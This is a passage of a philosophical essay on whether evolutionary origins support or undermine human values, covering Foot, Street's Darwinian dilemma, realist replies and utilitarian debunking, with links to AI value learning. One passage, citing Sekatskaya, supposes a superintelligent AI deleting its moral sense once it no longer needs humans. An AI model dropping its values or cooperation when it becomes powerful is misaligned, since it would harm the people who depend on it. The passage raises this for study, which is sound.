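The British philosopher Philippa Foot did want to show that some ways of living are good. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she built on work by the American philosopher Michael Thompson about sentences such as "the wolf hunts in packs". This sentence can be true even though some wolves are lame or live alone. It isn't a statistic either, since "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true even if most mayflies die too young to breed. Such sentences describe how a kind of creature lives, and Foot used them to judge individual creatures. She reasoned roughly as follows:

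1. Each species has a characteristic way of life, which includes how its members feed, protect themselves and raise their young.
2. A member that lacks what it needs for this life is defective in that respect. An oak with shallow roots is a defective oak, and a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is a defective wolf.
3. Humans live by cooperating and by acting for reasons, so they need to be able to trust promises and rely on each other's care.

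The conclusion is that someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him is defective as a human being, much as an idle wolf is defective as a wolf.

If Foot is right, "he ought to keep his promise" is no stranger a claim than "this oak has bad roots", which would answer Mackie's complaint that objective values are unlike anything else in the universe. Her view also doesn't require her to call every adaptation good. A trait is an adaptation because of its history, while Foot was interested in the part it plays in creatures' lives now. She allowed that people can choose not to have children without being defective, because a good human life involves more than surviving and reproducing.

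Foot's argument depends on which sentences describe the human way of life. "Humans keep promises" seems true, but so does "humans make war on their neighbours". Foot could answer that people need promises and that war ruins lives. However, a tribe that lives by raiding may need merciless warriors. If she leaves raiding out because it is a bad way to live, she is relying on a standard that she didn't get from describing the species.

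John McDowell raised another difficulty by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. It knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it can still ask why it should join the hunt when it could eat without helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same thought to evolved human traits. Whatever explains a trait, a rational person can ask whether to act on it or resist it. Foot replied that reasoning well about what to do is part of being a good human, so someone who understands what promises are for and sees no reason to keep his own is reasoning badly. This will satisfy people who already think that good reasoning includes concern for others, but a consistent free-rider, like Street's Caligula, will not accept that he has made a mistake.

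### Would other minds have similar values?

It would be odd to shape the whole future around human preferences if they were accidents of one species' history. They may not be, because unrelated species often evolve similar traits, such as the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins. In *Against Coercion*, a paper on AI alignment, Sekatskaya (2026) considers the possibility that moral values converge in the same way, which she calls evolutionary realism. Groups whose members are free to kill one another are prone to extinction, so she expects any social species to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group. She suggests that such rules may be objectively better for any beings who have to cooperate, even if the rules don't exist independently of all agents. They would not be moral facts in the moral realist's sense, because they would hold only for beings who need each other.

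A small calculation shows why such rules might not depend on the species. Suppose two neighbours can do each other a favour every day. Each favour takes 1 unit of benefit from the giver and gives 3 to the receiver, and if either neighbour stops, the other stops for good. On any day, the probability that they will meet again the next day is *w*. While both keep helping, each gains 2 a day and can expect 2 ÷ (1 − *w*) in total. A neighbour who stops today gains 3 and nothing afterwards. Helping is the better choice if 2 ÷ (1 − *w*) is greater than 3, which is true whenever *w* is greater than one third, whether the neighbours are people, dolphins or machines.

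The result changes if one neighbour becomes so powerful that the other's favours are worth less to her than the 1 she gives up by helping. Helping then leaves her worse off, however often they meet. Sekatskaya expects convergence only while cooperation benefits both sides, and she asks why a superintelligent AI that no longer needed humans would not delete its moral sense. Humans already have this kind of power over most animals, and few people treat animals as equal partners.

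The argument also works better for instrumental values than for final ones. If beavers and nightingales became as intelligent as people, but beavers still cared most about dams and nightingales about song, both would probably forbid murder and theft, because such rules help any society get things done. The two species could keep a treaty for centuries and still disagree about what to do with an empty valley.

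A defender can say that some final values would converge too. An animal that loves its friends for their own sake may be a more reliable ally than one that calculates, and a species with few, helpless young will probably evolve to love them. But these reasons depend on how the animals live and breed. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it was intelligent enough, but not necessarily a human one. If people lived under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees do drive the males out to die before winter, when the males would only eat stored food.

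The brothers belong to the hive, so even a rule against killing members of one's own group would need a large exception among Darwin's bees. The example is also a problem for anyone who thinks preferences are worth satisfying *because* they evolved, since an intelligent bee could defend killing her brothers on the same grounds. Foot could accept this, since she thought what is good in one species may be bad in another. Her view would give bees and humans different sets of standards, but it would not help a planner decide which of the two the future should contain.

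### Cruelty and hostility to outsiders

Some evolved tendencies are hard to admire. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions killing step-children and philandering, which are probably adaptations in several species. If humans turned out to have similar tendencies for similar reasons, that would not be a reason to act on them.

A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that ambition and the desire to dominate are as much a part of human nature as kindness. The commenter also says that concern for all of humanity is a late and strange development, so anyone who derives values from human evolution will probably arrive at tribalism. The author agrees that this was true on the savannah. But he thinks that in a world of eight billion people, some of them in nuclear-armed alliances, intelligent people should treat the whole species as their tribe, because conflict between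 smaller tribes could kill everyone.

This reply is convincing where hostility is dangerous to the people who show it. But suppose a rich country could seize the land of a small, unarmed people at no risk to itself. The seizure might well be adaptive, so the danger of extinction gives no reason against it. The author could appeal to fairness, but he describes fairness as a compact among members of a society, and the rich country may deny that the unarmed people are members. As Huxley saw, evolution gives no reason to prefer fairness to hostility, or hostility to fairness, because both evolved.

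### Preferences that fit a vanished world

Human preferences are best adapted to the lives of Stone Age hunter-gatherers in Africa, and farming and industry have changed people's surroundings much faster than selection could change their tastes. The love of sugar and fat is the usual example. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* discusses what an AI should do about it. The AI could let people eat what they like, give them what they would want if they had evolved for modern life, find a compromise, or develop better versions of the weight-loss drug Ozempic so that people's appetites fit their surroundings.

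The author answers that when a preference does serious harm and there is no easy fix, the AI should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved". He would take this process only a certain distance. A commenter points out that this looks like a continuation of Yudkowsky's proposal, not an alternative to it. The author largely agrees, and says that the ability to reflect and override an instinct is itself an evolved human capacity. That may be true, but a sweet tooth is evolved too, so evolutionary origin does not show whether people should follow the instinct or override it.

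Contraception makes it harder to treat maladaptive preferences as mistakes. In terms of fitness, a desire for sex that no longer leads to children is as badly matched to modern life as a desire for sugar that leads to diabetes. People who evolved for a world with reliable contraception would probably want sex less and babies more. Yet few childless couples think they have made an error that further evolution would correct. Most people do think eating themselves to death is an error, because they also want to live. If a harmless sweetener tasted as good as sugar, they would have no reason to give up sweet food, even though their taste for it would no longer serve its original purpose. The desire for sugar is a problem because it conflicts with other things they want, and its mismatch with the environment is not a further reason to reject it.

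### People who want different things

The commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* also doubts that humans share one set of values. Humans share most of their genes but have different blood types, so they might also have different ethical types. Some people want more freedom and others more order, and they cannot all get their way in the same country. The commenter thinks politics suggests a split closer to half and half than to a large majority with a few exceptions.

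The author replies that his definition covers only what the great majority share. The definition can include conditional preferences. If people who grow up in a threatened society reliably come to care more about social cohesion than individual freedom, that tendency may itself be an adaptation, and so part of human values. He admits he has not specified what to do if 96 to 98 per cent of people share some value for genetic reasons and the other 2 to 4 per cent carry different gene variants.

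The shared part is still useful. The author thinks it strongly favours avoiding extinction and any other irreversible choice people might regret, which nearly everyone could support. But the definition avoids the objection only because it leaves most disputed choices open. Choosing a goal for the next million years would still require a way to combine conflicting preferences, which a later section discusses.

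### Changing the preferences themselves

People may soon be able to change their descendants' preferences directly. In *Moral Decisions About Human Germ-Line Modification*, Adams argues that evolved morality is not a sure basis for deciding which heritable genetic changes to make, partly because it is imperfect and partly because genetic engineering could eventually change the innate mechanisms that produce moral judgements. He suggests relying instead on human characteristics that would stay the same however the genome changed.

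If engineers could alter sympathy, curiosity and the fear of death, it is hard to see which human characteristics would stay fixed, and those left might be too few to guide anyone. Present preferences do give some guidance, however. Almost all parents would refuse to have a child who could not love, and many would spare a child from crippling anxiety. Both traits evolved, so the parents must be judging them by something other than whether they evolved.

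The difficulty is greater when a change would also alter how people judge it. Suppose parents could make their children much less competitive. The parents value ambition and would regret its loss, but the children would be glad to live without it. If evolved preferences have special authority, the parents' view should prevail, because evolution produced their preferences and engineers produced the children's. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever remove an evolved preference, including the violent tempers that many people would like to lose.

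### "Because they are ours"

A defender of evolved preferences can stop appealing to evolution to justify them. Perhaps people have reason to protect their children, music and freedom simply because they care about them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended such a view of love in *The Reasons of Love* (2004), saying that his children have their special value to him because he loves them, and that he did not come to love them by first noticing how valuable they were. Bernard Williams argued in *The Human Prejudice* (2006) that people can give human beings special concern without believing that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe.

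*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* takes much the same position when the commenter asks what a taste for flowers has to do with ethics. The author answers that cities have flowers because humans like them, and that this is reason enough. He presumes that the liking evolved because flowers grew near good places to gather food, but he treats this as background.

Sekatskaya's thought experiment helps separate the two justifications. People are offered a reward for taking a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop them caring about babies and might make them enjoy killing babies. They know that they care about babies only because their species would otherwise have died out, and they would suffer no consequences for taking the pill. Sekatskaya thinks that people with a moral sense would still refuse.

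Now suppose scientists discover that a religious movement invented this compassion 3,000 years ago and parents have taught it ever since, or that it comes from a mutation that spread by luck and never affected anyone's fitness. People would surely refuse the pill just as firmly. If compassion were worth keeping because it evolved, either discovery should weaken their reason to refuse, but neither seems to.

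How we came to value something need not determine whether we should keep valuing it. The psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake" because he thinks it pleases mental faculties that evolved for other purposes, while other scientists think music itself helped our ancestors survive. A pianist does not need to know who is right before deciding whether to practise. Similarly, someone who met her closest friend because a teacher happened to seat them together has no reason to value the friendship less.

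| Preference | Would it count because it evolved? | Would it count because people hold it and stand by it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion for babies | Yes | Yes |
| Hostility to strangers | Yes, if it is an adaptation | Only for people who endorse it |
| Love of a particular poem | No | Yes |
| Attachment to a friend met by chance | Only the general capacity for friendship | Yes |

Some discoveries about a preference's origin matter. A man who learns that he dislikes his neighbours because of lies he heard as a child may stop disliking them. But he changes his mind because he no longer believes the lies, and he would have the same reason if his dislike also had an evolutionary cause.

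The choice between these justifications affects how people should treat artificial minds. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that people should not give moral weight to AIs that they can build to want only what is good for humans, because fairness evolved for dealings with other evolved creatures. Another commenter objects that the suffering of any sentient being matters, and would not want to switch this concern off even if it were an evolutionary mistake. If preferences count because people hold them, this concern counts in the same way as the liking for flowers. Acting on it could still be dangerous, but its being maladaptive would not be a reason to dismiss it.

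This fallback handles the sweet tooth and the violent temper fairly well, because people can disown a preference that conflicts with others they care about more. It does not make any preference correct in the realist's sense. Darwin's bees could stand by their sacred duty, and Caligula by his cruelty. A subjectivist can accept that, and so can Street, whose constructivism the next section discusses, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that human preferences were the right ones for any mind to have. The fallback also doesn't resolve the case of the parents and their uncompetitive children, since each generation can say that its preferences are its own.

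## Whether evolutionary origins undermine all our values

Someone who protects babies because she cares about them can keep doing so after learning that natural selection made her care. A moral realist also believes that babies' lives are valuable whatever anyone feels about them. That belief is more vulnerable, because people sometimes have to give up a belief when they find out how they came to hold it.

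### The belief pill

The philosopher Richard Joyce made this point in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) by imagining a pill that causes a belief. In the version in Artiga's *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, a woman discovers that she believes Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* only because she once swallowed such a pill. Her belief is true, and the discovery does not show otherwise. But the pill would have given her the same belief even if someone else had written the novel, so she has no reason to hold it until she finds other evidence, such as the novel's title page.

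Joyce thinks natural selection favoured belief in moral duties, because early humans who believed they had duties to one another probably cooperated better and left more offspring. This would have happened whether or not they really had any duties, so he concludes that people do not know any moral truths.

To calculate what the pill takes away, suppose someone gives a claim about value a 0.5 chance of being true before taking into account that people believe it.

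| | Selection produces the belief whether or not it is true | Selection tends to produce the belief only if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people believe the claim if it is true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that people believe the claim if it is false | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the claim is true, given that people believe it | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the first case, the answer is (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5, so people's belief in the claim gives her no evidence either way. In the second, it is (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. Even in the first case, her confidence does not fall. If she had started at 0.9 for some other good reason, she would still be at 0.9. How far evolutionary origins undermine our values therefore depends on whether we have any reasons for them that selection did not also supply.

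### The Darwinian dilemma

Joyce's target is moral knowledge in general. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, aims only at realism, and her argument covers all claims about what is good or worth doing, including those outside morality. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If realism is true, some claims about value are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
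3. Either selection's influence had something to do with those truths, or it had nothing to do with them.
4. If it had nothing to do with them, most beliefs about value are probably false, unless people have been extraordinarily lucky.
5. If it had something to do with them, selection must have favoured ancestors who could perceive those truths.
6. That is a worse scientific explanation than a simpler one, which is that valuing certain things led our ancestors to behave in ways that left more offspring.

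*Conclusion:* if realism is true, most beliefs about value are probably false. Street finds this far-fetched, so she rejects realism.

To support the first premise, she lists six judgements that people in almost every society make, including that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a favour. She then reverses each judgement. No society lives by the rule that a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it, and a creature that treated danger as a reason to go closer would soon die. Chimpanzees, too, tend to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

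Street claims that people inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than beliefs themselves, and that these tendencies influence the beliefs they form later. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill another man's children, and women might not hold it against them. She admits that such evolutionary claims are partly speculative, so her conclusion holds only if they are roughly right.

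She illustrates the fourth premise with a sailor who wants to reach Bermuda but lets the wind and tides carry his boat. He might arrive, but only by luck. If each of her six judgements had an even and independent chance of being true, the chance of all six being true would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. Realists may reject the assumption of even chances because they think they have excellent reasons to believe, for example, that parents should look after their children. Much of the debate is about whether they may use those reasons in reply.

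The sixth premise compares two explanations of the parents' belief. According to the tracking account, parents should in fact look after their children, and ancestors who could see this did better. According to Street's adaptive link account, the belief connected a situation with a useful response, like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who held the belief fed their children, so more of the children survived.

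The adaptive link account does not involve moral truth, so it avoids the puzzle of why perceiving moral truths would help anyone survive. An animal gains from noticing a fire because the fire can burn it, but a moral truth cannot physically harm anyone. Street adds that the tracking account has trouble explaining beliefs that many people now reject, such as the belief that outsiders matter less, since selection can hardly have favoured that belief because it was true. The adaptive link account explains it easily, because people who favoured their own group mostly helped relatives and others who could help them in return.

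Realists can't avoid this argument by attributing people's values to culture instead of genes. An argument of the same form applies to any scientific explanation that accounts for enough of those values without appealing to moral truth.

### Whether selection tracked moral truth

Artiga defends the tracking account by arguing that it is compatible with the adaptive link account. His example is the cricket, which has fine hairs near its tail that respond to moving air. When a predator lunges, a nerve fires and the cricket jumps away. The system evolved partly because the nerve usually fired when a predator was near, and partly because the cricket then escaped. An accurate signal would have been useless if the cricket had not acted on it. Similarly, moral beliefs may have helped our ancestors both because they were often true and because they led to useful behaviour. If so, Street cannot rule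 out the tracking account by establishing the adaptive link account.

But accuracy helps the cricket in an obvious way. If its nerve fired at random, the cricket would waste energy on false alarms and miss real predators. An ancestor who believed she had a duty to feed her child would have fed it, and the child would have survived just as well, even if there were no duties. Artiga does not claim to have shown that selection tracked moral truth, only that the case against this is weak. He points out that some realists think moral facts have effects, and that doubts about this are older than Street's argument. This is fair, but a realist who thinks moral facts have effects still has to explain which of those effects made the facts worth detecting.

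He also objects to Street's claim that her explanation is simpler because it does not need moral truths. Street grants the realist those truths at the start of her dilemma, so it seems unfair to count them later as an extra assumption. However, the tracking account also requires moral truths to explain something about human evolution, and granting that they exist does not establish that they do.

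Hofmann (2018), in *Evolution and Ethics*, questions the inference that a capacity is unreliable because selection favours whatever increases fitness. Eyes evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, and they helped by being reliable. He suggests that praise and blame could have made moral judgement reliable too. If Jones has had an accident and Kim ought to help him, neighbours who recognise this will praise her for helping and blame her for walking past. Where a bad reputation can lead to exclusion from the group, people do better if they judge their duties correctly.

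But Kim would gain just as much by sharing her neighbours' mistakes. If everyone in her village wrongly believed that people ought to drive strangers away, she would earn praise for throwing stones at them. Hofmann's account therefore works only if most people in the group can already detect moral facts, and he accepts this condition. He says that explaining how anyone detects them is an old problem for realists, and that evolution adds nothing to it. He may be right, but his account can't answer Street until that problem is solved.

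### Facts that link survival with goodness

Other realists reject the fifth premise. They argue that beliefs about value might match the truth without being caused by it, because some third factor is connected with both. Similarly, a barometer falls before a storm because low pressure affects both.

David Enoch's third factor is survival. According to Hofmann, Enoch assumes that survival and reproductive success are at least somewhat good. Selection led people to value things that helped them survive, so if survival is good, many of those things are good too, and our ancestors could come to value them without perceiving that they were good. Erik Wielenberg instead assumes that human beings have rights. Roughly, he thinks they have rights because of their mental abilities, and a person needs those same abilities to believe that she has rights. So if anyone has rights, people who believe they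 have them are correct.

Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, argues that evolution could have led people to true value judgements through pleasure and pain. Animals that enjoyed nourishing food, sex and the welfare of their young pursued these things harder and left more offspring, while pain led them to avoid injury. People came to think well of what they enjoyed and badly of what hurt. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, and pain usually bad, then these judgements are mostly true, because the pleasure that selection attached to activities such as eating makes them good.

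Skarsaune does not try to prove that pleasure is good and pain bad, but argues that if they are not, people are wrong to choose food they like, take aspirin for a headache or want an anaesthetic for root-canal surgery. Many or most of their beliefs about value would then be false on any theory, so a realist need not be embarrassed to say so.

He concedes that pleasure and pain account for only some of what people value. Selection also seems to have favoured returning good for good and ill for ill, admiring altruists and caring less about outsiders. He thinks these tendencies have less power over what people believe. Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and many people now reject the idea that outsiders matter less, but hardly anyone can avoid thinking it bad to starve. How far this weakens the evolutionary challenge to our values depends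 partly on how strong each influence has been, which is a question for biologists and psychologists.

Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. If disliking a sensation is part of what makes it pain, she argues, then its badness depends on the sufferer's attitude and is not the kind of fact a realist needs. If a sensation could instead be pain without anyone disliking it, a drug might lead a man with a broken leg to enjoy the sensation, and it is hard to believe that he would still have a reason to stop it for its own sake.

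Skarsaune replies that Street treats disliking a sensation and judging it bad as the same attitude. Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel claim that pain is bad for a person who minds it, even if he sincerely judges that it isn't. They never claimed that it would be bad for someone who did not mind it. This reply seems right, because "Agony is bad for the person who feels it" could be true whatever anyone thought or wanted, even if agony consists partly in wanting a feeling to stop.

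A harder problem is that each third factor starts with a claim about value. If selection would have led people to believe that survival or pleasure is good even if it were not, a realist who uses this belief to defend her other beliefs resembles the woman who took the pill and argues that it must be reliable because it made her believe that Proust wrote the novel, and he did. The realist can answer that every argument needs a starting point, and that few beliefs are firmer than the belief that agony is bad. If so, she has shown that realism is consistent with evolution, but she has not given anyone a new reason to accept her starting point.

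These replies also do not help us choose what to optimise for. Someone who assumes that survival is good will conclude that selection pushed people towards the truth about survival, and someone who assumes that pleasure is good will conclude the same about pleasure.

### Moral facts as natural facts

David Copp, a naturalist realist, holds roughly that a moral rule is correct if a society would best meet its needs by accepting it. Societies need their members to cooperate, and our ancestors left more descendants when they cooperated. Selection would therefore have pushed people towards approximately the right rules. Copp calls this quasi-tracking because he does not claim that it fully tracks moral truth.

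Street agrees that what helps people reproduce overlaps with what Copp counts as moral, but according to Artiga, she replied that Copp needs to explain this overlap and does not. Her original paper shows why it needs explaining. Naturalists use moral beliefs they already hold to work out which natural facts are the moral ones. For example, they are sure that Hitler was depraved, so they look for an account of depravity that fits his psychology. But selection influenced those beliefs too. If people had evolved to care about their community as ants do, and hardly at all about their own survival, their philosophers might have identified goodness with different natural facts. Realists have to say that at least one group would be mistaken, and they need a reason to think it is not their own.

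Some naturalists avoid this by making the facts depend on people's attitudes. Peter Railton identifies a person's good with what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Street imagines a woman called Ann whose informed wishes include a long life. If Ann changed so much that her informed wishes no longer included a long life, it would no longer be part of her good. Street doesn't object to this view, because she counts it as antirealist. For the same reason, she could accept Sekatskaya's rules for beings who have to cooperate.

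### Reasoning beyond instinct

Evolution did not select for understanding quantum field theory, but some people now understand it because they trained abilities that evolved for other purposes. William FitzPatrick, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that moral realists have usually thought people learn moral truths in much the same way. For example, someone may come to believe that slavery is wrong because she has grasped that human beings have equal dignity. He warns that anyone who offers a single evolutionary explanation of all moral beliefs has already assumed that nobody acquires a moral belief by grasping a truth.

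Street accepts that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but she argues that people can only test some of their values against others. For example, a woman may stop despising foreigners because her contempt conflicts with her belief that suffering matters whoever feels it. If natural selection produced both attitudes regardless of whether they were true, the woman is using one unreliable attitude to correct another.

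How far reflection can support a belief depends largely on whether it does more than remove inconsistencies. Suppose people who reflect would keep a true belief 80 per cent of the time and a false one 30 per cent of the time. If a belief has a 50 per cent chance of being true before reflection and survives it, that chance rises to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73 per cent. If reflection only checks whether beliefs fit together, a false belief that fits the rest will survive as often as a true one, and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

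Physicists can run experiments as well as check for consistency, and an experiment may contradict everything they expected. Mathematicians manage without experiments, though, and higher-dimensional topology is another of FitzPatrick's examples. Street replies that a specialised ability is unlikely to appear by accident. Selection favoured simpler abilities to learn about physical objects, and astrophysics extends those abilities. She thinks an accidental ability to grasp moral truths would be as surprising as an eye that evolved as a by-product of something unrelated.

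A realist can deny that moral reasoning is so specialised. The ability to apply a rule consistently may be all a person needs to see that an argument for enslaving others would equally justify their own enslavement. This reply works well for some moral conclusions but less well for final values, because reasoning about them needs a premise about what is worth having.

### Whether the argument proves too much

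Katia Vavova argues that debunkers face a dilemma of their own. Katzke, in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, sets out two principles they might rely on:

- People should give up a belief if they have no good reason to think it true.
- People should give up a belief if they have good reason to think it mistaken.

Both principles require a good reason to be independent of the beliefs in question. Vavova objects that the first principle would undermine almost all beliefs. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them, so people would have to stop believing in tables and trees. Parfit made a similar point about a clock. If a despot demanded proof that the clock was correct but allowed no assumptions about the time, nobody could provide it, though the clock might still be correct.

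The second principle doesn't undermine trust in the senses, but it requires the debunker to show that selection probably led people into error. For that he needs the premise that true moral beliefs differ from adaptive ones, which is itself a moral claim. If debunkers may use it, realists may presumably use the claim that pain is bad. But the debunker has no evidence of error if nobody may use moral claims. The calculation about the pill relies on the same premise, since selection can produce a false belief only if what is adaptive to believe and what is true can differ.

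Street's remarks about fires suggest a way to separate morality from the senses. The best explanation of why animals can see fires and predators involves fires and predators. Scientists use their eyes to find this out, but what they find supports their trust in their eyes. When they ask why parents value their children, they find an explanation that does not involve moral truth. This difference is real, but Vavova can still say that the second principle requires evidence of error, and that a lack of support is not such evidence.

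Katzke proposes that Street accept the second principle and stay neutral about whether true and adaptive moral beliefs differ. Nearly all realists already believe that they differ, since only a Social Darwinist thinks that whatever is adaptive is right. Realists would therefore supply the premise that undermines their own view. Katzke allows one exception, an imaginary realist called Gabe who thinks that right and wrong depend on what is adaptive. Gabe has no reason to distrust beliefs that selection gave him, so he escapes the argument. He would still have to defend fitness as the standard of goodness against the objections that Spencer's followers face.

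Other realists can resist Katzke's version by saying where true values differ from adaptive ones. A realist may hold that contempt for outsiders and love for one's children are both adaptive, but that the contempt is wrong and the love is right. If she knows this, she can correct for some of selection's influence. Street would deny that she is entitled to these judgements while all of them are in question. Neither side then has an argument whose premises the other must accept.

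### Street's constructivism

In Street's own view, nothing was valuable before life began. Then creatures evolved that valued things, and those that valued their own survival tended to last. She describes a form of constructivism as an example of an antirealist theory. On this theory, a claim about a person's reasons is true if it would be among that person's judgements in reflective equilibrium, the state the person would reach by examining all their judgements in light of each other and the facts.

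Constructivism removes the coincidence that troubles realists. Selection led people to think it bad to break their bones, and constructivists hold that this judgement is true because it survives when people examine it alongside their other judgements. People can still make mistakes. For example, a man who thinks foreigners deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would give up this belief in reflective equilibrium.

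In the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), Parfit argued that Street's view amounts to nihilism. He began by asking whether her theory applies to itself. If the theory is true whatever anyone thinks, it is a realist claim about reasons, and her own argument threatens it. Street replied that the theory is true only for people whose values imply it. But someone called Abe might have values that imply realism, and her theory would then make realism true for him. She admitted that this result was unwelcome and unstable. Katzke thinks Street should say that nobody's consistent beliefs imply realism, because the Darwinian argument shows that realism undermines itself. Gabe may again be an exception, and this answer depends on the Darwinian argument being sound.

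Parfit's other complaint concerns final values, which are views about what is worth having for its own sake. Street accepts that her coherent Caligula makes no mistake, though she thinks very few real people are like him. Parfit inferred that on her view people can be wrong about what is useful but never about their final values, so those values would no longer be convictions. Katzke answers that final values can also conflict. A creature cannot consistently value both its own death and the survival of all creatures, so if it values both, it must be wrong about at least one.

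Katzke's answer shows that constructivists can make sense of mistakes about final value, but they may not be able to detect many of them this way. A hedonist and a preference theorist can both have perfectly consistent values, and no further fact would then decide whose values should shape the next million years. Many people would not call this view nihilism, since both have reasons to act, but it does give up the idea of a value that is correct for everyone.

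Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard hope to keep that idea by deriving values from agency itself. Parfit objected that something can be true *for* everyone without being true. If there were no atheists, he pointed out, God's existence would be "true for" everyone, but God might still not exist. Katzke replies that Korsgaard's claim does not depend on who happens to be alive. If a value followed from the standpoint of every possible agent, no agent could consistently reject it. In discussing Caligula, Street assumes that concern for others does not follow from every possible agent's standpoint.

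### Moral truths that nobody may know

Even if every realist reply fails, the Darwinian argument threatens people's knowledge of realist values but does not disprove the existence of those values. Street reaches antirealism by adding that people clearly do know some things about value, so a theory that implies otherwise must be wrong. A realist can reject this step and accept that people know very little about value. Skarsaune observes that realists should expect more error than antirealists do, though he thinks they can avoid such extreme scepticism.

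Accepting the Darwinian argument would leave moral realists with little support for their view because, as Artiga notes, people's moral beliefs are probably their best evidence that there are moral facts at all. But losing that support would not be evidence against realism. For that, a critic would need something like Mackie's argument that objective values are too strange to exist. A hedonist who accepts the Darwinian argument is in the same position as the woman who took the pill, unless introspection reveals directly that pleasure is good, as Hewitt and Sinhababu believe. He may be right that pleasure is the only final good, but he has no independent way to check.

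## Using evolutionary origins to reject some values and keep others

Several philosophers use debunking arguments selectively, rejecting the values that natural selection explains and keeping those that reason supports. A hedonist who cannot check his belief that pleasure is the only final good might hope to find another value this way, one that selection did not give him. The best-known example of this approach is *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012).

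### Benevolence and egoism

De Lazari-Radek and Singer start from a problem that Sidgwick left unsolved. He thought reason supported egoism, the view that each person should pursue only their own good. He thought it also supported universal benevolence, the view that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. The two conflict whenever someone could help a stranger at a cost to herself, and Sidgwick could not find a way to choose between them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolution provides one:

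1. An intuition is unreliable if a process that does not track truth, such as natural selection, plausibly explains it.
2. Selection plausibly explains why people favour themselves and their families.
3. Selection does not explain belief in universal benevolence, because people who act on it will sometimes sacrifice their vital interests for strangers.
4. People came to believe in universal benevolence by using reason, as they do in mathematics.

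*Conclusion:* belief in universal benevolence is justified, and intuitions in favour of egoism and partiality are not.

To see how this could break Sidgwick's tie, suppose that exactly one of the two principles is correct and that he starts out 50 per cent confident in each. A correct principle has an 80 per cent chance of seeming evident to him, and an incorrect one a 20 per cent chance. Both seem evident, so he stays at 50 per cent. But if selection would have made egoism seem evident whether or not it was correct, its appeal is no evidence for it. Only the evidence for benevolence remains, and his confidence in it rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80 per cent. If the appeal of benevolence has a similar explanation, he goes back to 50 per cent.

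The argument would also help utilitarians, who think people should produce the greatest total well-being. Jaquet (2018) explains in *Evolution and utilitarianism* that critics say utilitarianism demands too much, can require punishing the innocent, and approves of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. These objections rely on beliefs about family duties, deserved punishment and personal violence. If those beliefs are unjustified because selection shaped them, the objections lose their support.

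Some critics deny that egoism and benevolence differ in the way the argument requires. Crisp (2016) held in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* that egoism is no more and no less open to debunking than benevolence, and Andes (2019) argues in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that benevolence is open to debunking too. Kahane (2014) doubts in *Evolution and Impartiality* that selection explains egoism. Selection probably led people to give priority to themselves and their relatives, but an egoist thinks he has reason to promote only his own good. Someone who lived that way would have done badly in our ancestors' small, close communities, so selection may instead explain why most people reject egoism.

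### Whether the argument reaches well-being

Kahane's main objection accepts all the evolutionary claims. Universal benevolence requires people to give equal weight to everyone's good, but it doesn't specify what that good is. A planner who accepts it still has to decide whether people are better off in the world of bliss or the world of completed projects. De Lazari-Radek and Singer believe that pleasure is good and pain is bad, but few beliefs are easier to explain by natural selection. The first premise of their own argument implies that they should stop relying on the belief that pain is bad.

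Stranger views of the good might survive evolutionary debunking. Kahane suggests the view that the best life consists of ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths, or of celibate communion with God, and Jaquet adds the masochist's belief that pain is good. A utilitarian who kept only such beliefs might want a future full of fasting hermits. Kahane expects de Lazari-Radek and Singer to find this as absurd as he does. But they could reject it only by insisting on their intuition that suffering is bad, and Singer has spent much of his career criticising people who defend their views this way.

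De Lazari-Radek and Singer noticed that benevolence needs a theory of well-being, but answered that if debunking arguments undermine every such theory, they give none an advantage over the others. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great. If they learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they should not simply resume their disagreement.

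Kahane argues that each of several ways to defend the belief that pain is bad would also defend partiality, the view that people may favour themselves and those close to them.

| Defence of the belief that pain is bad | What it implies about partiality |
|---|---|
| Selection does not explain the belief | Selection could favour looking after oneself only together with some view of what is good for oneself, so it would be odd if it explained partiality but not the belief about pain |
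| Reason supports the belief independently | Many people think reason supports partiality too |
| People may rely on their firmest convictions | Many people are firmly convinced that they may favour their own children |
| Realism is false, so the belief does not have to match an independent fact | The same applies to partiality, and impartiality becomes harder to defend because most people's attitudes are partial |

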